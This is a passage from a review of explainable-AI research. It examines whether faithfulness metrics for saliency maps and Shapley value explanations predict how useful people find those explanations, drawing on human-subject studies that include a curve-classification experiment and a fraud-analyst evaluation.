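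Deletion scores were only weakly related to utility, and the relationship may have been negative. The least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks were among the best on deletion. Six methods and three tasks are too few to establish that better deletion scores make explanations less useful. Utility also varied by task, so no fixed ranking of methods could have predicted all the results. Saliency, for example, was one of the least useful methods for huskies and one of the most useful for leaves.

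No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not what the model detected there. If the ears of both species are important and look alike, highlighting them doesn't show people which shape leads to which prediction. In their data, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. This fits the explanation, although the three tasks also differed in other ways.

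Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had 166 people estimate a classifier's accuracy from one of three kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM helped people most, guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores, and people trusted all three about equally. Some automatic scores correlated with people's understanding, but often in counterintuitive ways. Guided backpropagation had worked best for people in Biessmann and Refiano's study, where they had to recognise a face rather than judge a classifier.

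Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods' heat maps also look different. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing only the correctness of the explanation. They generated wavy curves and added a peak or a valley at a random place on each. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature, and a heat map overlapped with the feature's true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of 200 participants saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

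| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower at the 70% and 55% levels than at 100%, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. Once the heat map was wrong enough, making it worse had little further effect, perhaps because people were already close to the 50% accuracy they would have got by guessing.

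This is the best evidence here that more accurate explanations can help people understand a model. It also suggests that studies of existing methods find weak correlations because small differences in faithfulness may have no detectable effect. Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and 9 of those 23 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

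People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, although their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heat maps were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise.

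The experiment measured correctness by overlap with a known location, not by deletion or insertion AUC, so it doesn't show how large a difference in either metric people would notice. Because the simulated AI was always right, the experiment also couldn't test whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning.

### The fraud analyst study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the eight formulations of Shapley values from their audit on 37 people. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy.

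For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. They usually also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

Each participant reviewed cases under different conditions (a within-subjects design). The formulation varied at random, participants didn't know which one they were seeing, and some cases had no explanation, as a control. The researchers analysed the results with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that allow for differences between groups, such as some people being generally more confident than others. The regressions also controlled for the dataset, the type of risk model, the risk model's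 uncertainty and error on each case, and the participant's experience.

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 turns a 50% chance into a 60% chance. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average-value baseline | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
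| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No formulation reliably improved people's accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the zero baseline is 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 1.52. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to between 74% and 86% with one. The results therefore don't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. No formulation shortened the median decision time either, and the zero baseline lengthened it by about 16%.

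Clarity and confidence depended much more on the formulation. People found joint-marginal explanations significantly clearer than average, and zero-baseline, uniform and filtered conditional explanations more confusing. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. More confidence without more accuracy is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people followed the model's mistakes more often. Showing that would require a separate comparison of cases where the model was wrong.

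To test whether automatic metrics predict these reactions, the researchers added each explanation's metric values to the mixed-effects models as predictors of clarity and confidence, with the same controls. If good deletion or insertion scores made explanations clearer, cases with better scores should have had higher odds of a "clear" rating. None of the standard metrics had a positive association with either outcome. Sparsity, which measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features, had a negative association with confidence, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

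The averages for the eight formulations show the same pattern. The Spearman correlation between clarity and the published metric score is −0.41 for deletion AUC, −0.67 for insertion AUC and −0.85 for Recall at 1, where a negative value means that formulations with better scores tended to be less clear. Only the correlation for Recall at 1 is significant at the 5% level. Recall here measured how well a network reproduced each formulation's own values, so the result doesn't mean that people dislike accurate Shapley values in general.

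Several features of the study limit what it can show about the metrics:

- Participants saw only four features, while deletion and insertion AUC depend on the whole ranking. Two attributions could look identical on screen and have different scores.
- The explanations came from the network's approximations, so people were often rating something other than the exact values, especially for the counterfactual version.
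- There were only five professional analysts. They were no more accurate than the others, but five people are too few to show how the profession would respond.
- All the cases were tabular and the reviews took place in a controlled setting, so the results may not apply to images or text, or to analysts who have used the same explanations for months.

### Faithfulness and usefulness as separate goals

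A common reply to these studies is that faithfulness metrics were never meant to measure usefulness. *Less is More* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for images, argues that attributions should identify the inputs that influenced a model's decision and should therefore be evaluated "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics".

The reply is right about overlap and clarity, because a faithful attribution of a flawed model can do badly on both. A low correlation between deletion AUC and either standard is therefore not evidence that deletion AUC measures faithfulness badly. The reply is also partly right about decisions, because people may fail to use a faithful explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, as many did in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

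But the reply doesn't show that the metrics measure faithfulness well. Leaving people out of a test removes their biases, but it doesn't fix a misleading baseline or an unnatural input. It also doesn't justify treating a better deletion score as evidence that an explanation will help its users. Baer and colleagues report that researchers often make this assumption. Only a test with people can support it.

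There is also no agreement on what an attribution should be for, and Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that this undermines the evaluation of heat maps. A developer looking for errors in a model may want a faithful attribution even if only an expert can read it. A lender needs its notices to be both faithful and understandable to applicants, and it can only learn whether applicants understand a notice by testing it on them.
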